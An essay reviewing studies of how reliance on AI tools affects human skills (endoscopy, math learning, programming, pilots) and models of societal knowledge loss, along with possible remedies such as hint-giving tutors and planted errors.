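Endoscopists search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without this software once they had got used to it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, they followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. If the patients were similar, about one in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors would have found before but now missed.

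The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and because this wasn't a randomized experiment, the patients or the season may explain some of it. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. They may have lost the habit of looking hard rather than the skill itself. If so, they might get it back quickly. The review's search found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians perform worse without AI after they have used it.

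A small loss like this may hardly matter while the software works. Suppose the software misses 10 adenomas in 100 and the doctor spots half of those, so five go unnoticed. If her skill declines and she spots only four, six go unnoticed. But if a faulty update makes the software miss 50 in 100, 30 will go unnoticed instead of 25. She will also take longer to realize that the software has got worse, because she would learn this from spotting adenomas it missed, and she now spots fewer of them.

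Dependence on AI may keep beginners from gaining skill in the first place. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practiced math problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practice with only their books, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

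| Compared with pupils who had only books | Scores in practice | Scores in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less. This suggests that people who rely on a chatbot may not notice their skills slipping, and so may not stop using it.

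In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) gives the average scores as 50 percent for people who had the assistant and 67 percent for people who didn't. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

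The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is close to the skill needed to catch an AI's mistakes. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned. Shen and Tamkin didn't plan the breakdown by question type in advance, and they tested only one hour of work with an unfamiliar library, so the result may not hold over a career. It isn't only about novices, since more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

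Newer studies mostly agree. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. This may be partly because people who were struggling asked more often.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Perhaps contests that ban AI select people who use it to practice more rather than to avoid practicing, or perhaps very talented people improve whatever they do.

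None of this shows that whole professions are getting worse. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but they may be learning other things instead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't measure it.

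Most of these studies also measure how well people do the work alone, not how well they catch a machine's mistakes. A study of pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) comes closer. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. Even pilots who rarely practiced could still control the plane by hand. The pilots as a group had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better. If this holds for other work, people could still be able to do a job but lose much of the skill they need to supervise a machine that does it.

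### What if everyone stops learning?

A programmer who lets an AI fix strange bugs may be making a sensible choice, but she also stops posting the solutions where others can find them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The quality of the posts hardly changed, which suggests that the lost posts weren't all trivial questions.

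Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of how far this could go. It rests on these assumptions:

- A good decision takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worthless without the general knowledge.
- Someone who works hard on her own case also adds a little to everybody's general knowledge, but she ignores this benefit when deciding how hard to work.
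- AI gives advice about particular cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- Everyone is alike, and each generation makes one round of decisions before the next replaces it.

Let X be how precise a generation's general knowledge is, N what its effort adds, and D how much the world changes before the next generation arrives. Then the next generation's knowledge follows from:

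1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + N) + D

When AI gives better advice about particular cases, people have less reason to work on those cases themselves, so the next generation inherits less general knowledge. Because general knowledge makes effort worthwhile, that generation has even less reason to try. This happens even though each person makes the best choice for herself.

General knowledge can disappear completely only if people cut their effort sharply when it benefits them less. Economists call this sensitivity elasticity, and it would have to be above 4, meaning that a 10 percent fall in the benefit from effort makes people cut effort by more than a third.

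The threshold elasticity is 4 because of how effort changes when very little knowledge, X, is left. The effort needed to keep X steady is then proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

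Above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI keeps its knowledge if it starts with enough, but if the AI is accurate enough, the society loses all its knowledge no matter how much it had at first. Below 4, no finite level of accuracy causes a collapse, but shared knowledge still shrinks as AI becomes more accurate, and eventually people are worse off than they would be with a less accurate AI.

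Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity. Estimates of how working hours respond to pay are usually well below 1. People may give up learning more readily than work when an AI will tell them the answer for free, but an elasticity of 4 is still high. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep people working when the private benefit falls. Medical schools, for example, still require students to learn anatomy even though chatbots can answer questions about it.

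The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is already false in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge in their model, the total no longer falls to zero, though better advice about particular cases still reduces it. This adds to the supply of knowledge more than it helps people check it. If AI systems made all the discoveries and people stopped working on the subject, there could be plenty of knowledge but nobody who could tell when some of it was wrong.

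An AI can also learn the mistakes that people fail to catch. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models a system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs. In this model, if the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn across different settings. Replacing several specialized systems with one general system makes people's learning worse on at least one subject.

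### Questions that nobody asks

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They worry, in part, that scientists will drift toward questions that suit the tools. A psychologist who uses a language model in place of human participants can run a thousand simulated surveys in an afternoon, but she can't watch how a simulated person behaves when hungry. If her colleagues do the same, they may believe they have tested every plausible hypothesis when they have tested only those that suit a language model.

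Messeri and Crockett make their argument without measuring any narrowing, but there is some evidence of it. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published far more and were cited far more, while research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. The effect is small, and much of the AI was older and more specialized than today's chatbots.

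Relying on fewer methods makes mistakes harder to notice because scientists often discover a method's flaws when a different method gives a different answer. If everyone studies voters by simulating them, there will be no field studies to contradict the simulations.

A person who notices a mistake also has to change her mind to correct it. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) is about people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh describes Claire, who grew up among racists, has learned that there is no evidence for their views, and wants to stop believing them. She remains free to change her mind, but AI could make this harder in three ways. Propagandists could use it to target her, social media algorithms could keep her among people who agree with her old beliefs, and she could keep seeing statistics without their causes. For example, she might see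 that white people in her society earn more and take this as support for her old belief.

Coeckelbergh mostly has social media in mind. A chatbot that explains things well might help Claire, who could ask it why incomes differ and get an answer about schools, inheritance and discrimination. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that when people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

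A chatbot that talks Claire out of her racism may not give her more control over her beliefs. If she changed her mind because she followed the argument, she can defend her new view and notice if a later argument is bad. If she only took the chatbot's word for it, she and her neighbors are still better off, but another chatbot could talk her back into racism.

### Haven't people always worried about this?

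In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king may well have been right about memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get it back. Calculators caused similar alarm. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators in class mostly kept their pencil-and-paper skills, although fourth graders got worse with sustained use.

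These are good reasons not to panic about lost skills in general, but they are weaker evidence about the skill of noticing errors. A calculator is almost never wrong, so it matters little whether its user would notice a mistake. It also does only one kind of task, whereas a chatbot can take over the arithmetic, the essay and the checking of both.

Earlier tools also did some harm. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew, who hadn't trained to fly by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Automation has very probably saved many more lives than that. But the pilots had to take over just when flying was hardest, and anyone who supervises a usually reliable machine is in a similar position.

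Another reply is that a society needs only a few people who can still do the work. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the collapse model assumes everyone is alike and generations never overlap, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. In reality, knowledge depends on some people more than others, and most people could forget all their chemistry with little harm to the field.

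A few specialists can also check a system for many users, since a random sample of its answers is as informative with a billion users as with a thousand. This seems to be the best reply to the self-undermining argument, because it lets us accept that most people will lose the ability to notice errors but deny that this matters.

But specialists start as beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks and the next generation never learns from working alongside experts. A hospital that wants ten radiologists who can check the software in 2050 needs to train some now, paying them to read scans more slowly, and perhaps less accurately, than the software does. A hospital has little reason to do this if it can hire radiologists trained elsewhere.

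Specialists also can't judge answers that are beyond any human, however much they practice, but the cause is the gap in ability rather than dependence.

People can sometimes narrow the gap by learning from the machine. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After decades of little change, human play improved once such programs existed. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better. Some players may have just memorized the programs' openings. But four chess grandmasters got better at certain positions after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero, so people seem able to learn more than particular moves.

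Go professionals had unusually good conditions for learning from AI. They play tournaments without it, so they gain nothing by letting it think for them. They can also try their own move and see within seconds how much worse it is than the program's. People who use AI to learn history have neither advantage.

### Which remedies work?

The Turkish experiment suggests that a tutor should give hints and withhold answers. It doesn't quite prove this, because teachers had also supplied the hint-giving chatbot with the correct solutions and common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot got only about half the problems right. Pupils who used the hints did no better in the exam than pupils with books, so the design avoided harm but added no learning that the exam could detect.

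Other tutors have done better. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, but the tests came right after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered later.

Adults can try to use an ordinary chatbot in a similar way. In the study by Shen and Tamkin, the four programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may just have been more curious, but asking a few questions afterwards takes little effort.

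Making people think before they see the AI's answer also helps. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw an explanation with each suggestion. They also rated the designs that helped most the lowest, so a company that trains and sells its product based on what users like has little reason to include them. The study measured overreliance during the experiment, not whether people kept any skill afterward.

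Lange hopes that weighing an AI's answer against their own reasons will keep experts in practice. That seems plausible for a doctor who forms her own view first. But few people click through to a chatbot's sources, and a tired doctor with forty scans to read may barely consider her own reasons.

Regular periods without AI are more demanding, and some people cheat. In an early pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Supervised exams and contests avoid this problem and give people a reason to practice beforehand. They also reveal who has lost the skill, which people may not realize about themselves.

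Unaided practice could harm patients if a doctor misses something the software would have caught. An endoscopist could instead practice on recorded procedures in which other doctors have already found the adenomas.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a much stranger remedy, in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. In the version they find best, the regulator permanently limits the advice's accuracy. If people's general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first blocks the advice completely until they have rebuilt it. This follows from the model, but it would mean giving a patient a worse diagnosis today so that people she will never meet keep learning medicine. Justifying that would take much better evidence, because the argument relies on an elasticity that hasn't been measured.

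Planting mistakes is more promising than unaided practice because it more directly exercises the skill of catching the machine's mistakes. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check, both to keep staff looking and to show managers who has stopped. A hospital could similarly add scans with known tumors and a false "all clear" to a radiologist's queue, then tell her immediately which ones she missed.

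But people can plant an error only if they know the right answer. A history teacher could change a date in a chatbot's account of July 1914 to see whether her students notice, but she couldn't run the same test on how much blame the account gives Russia.
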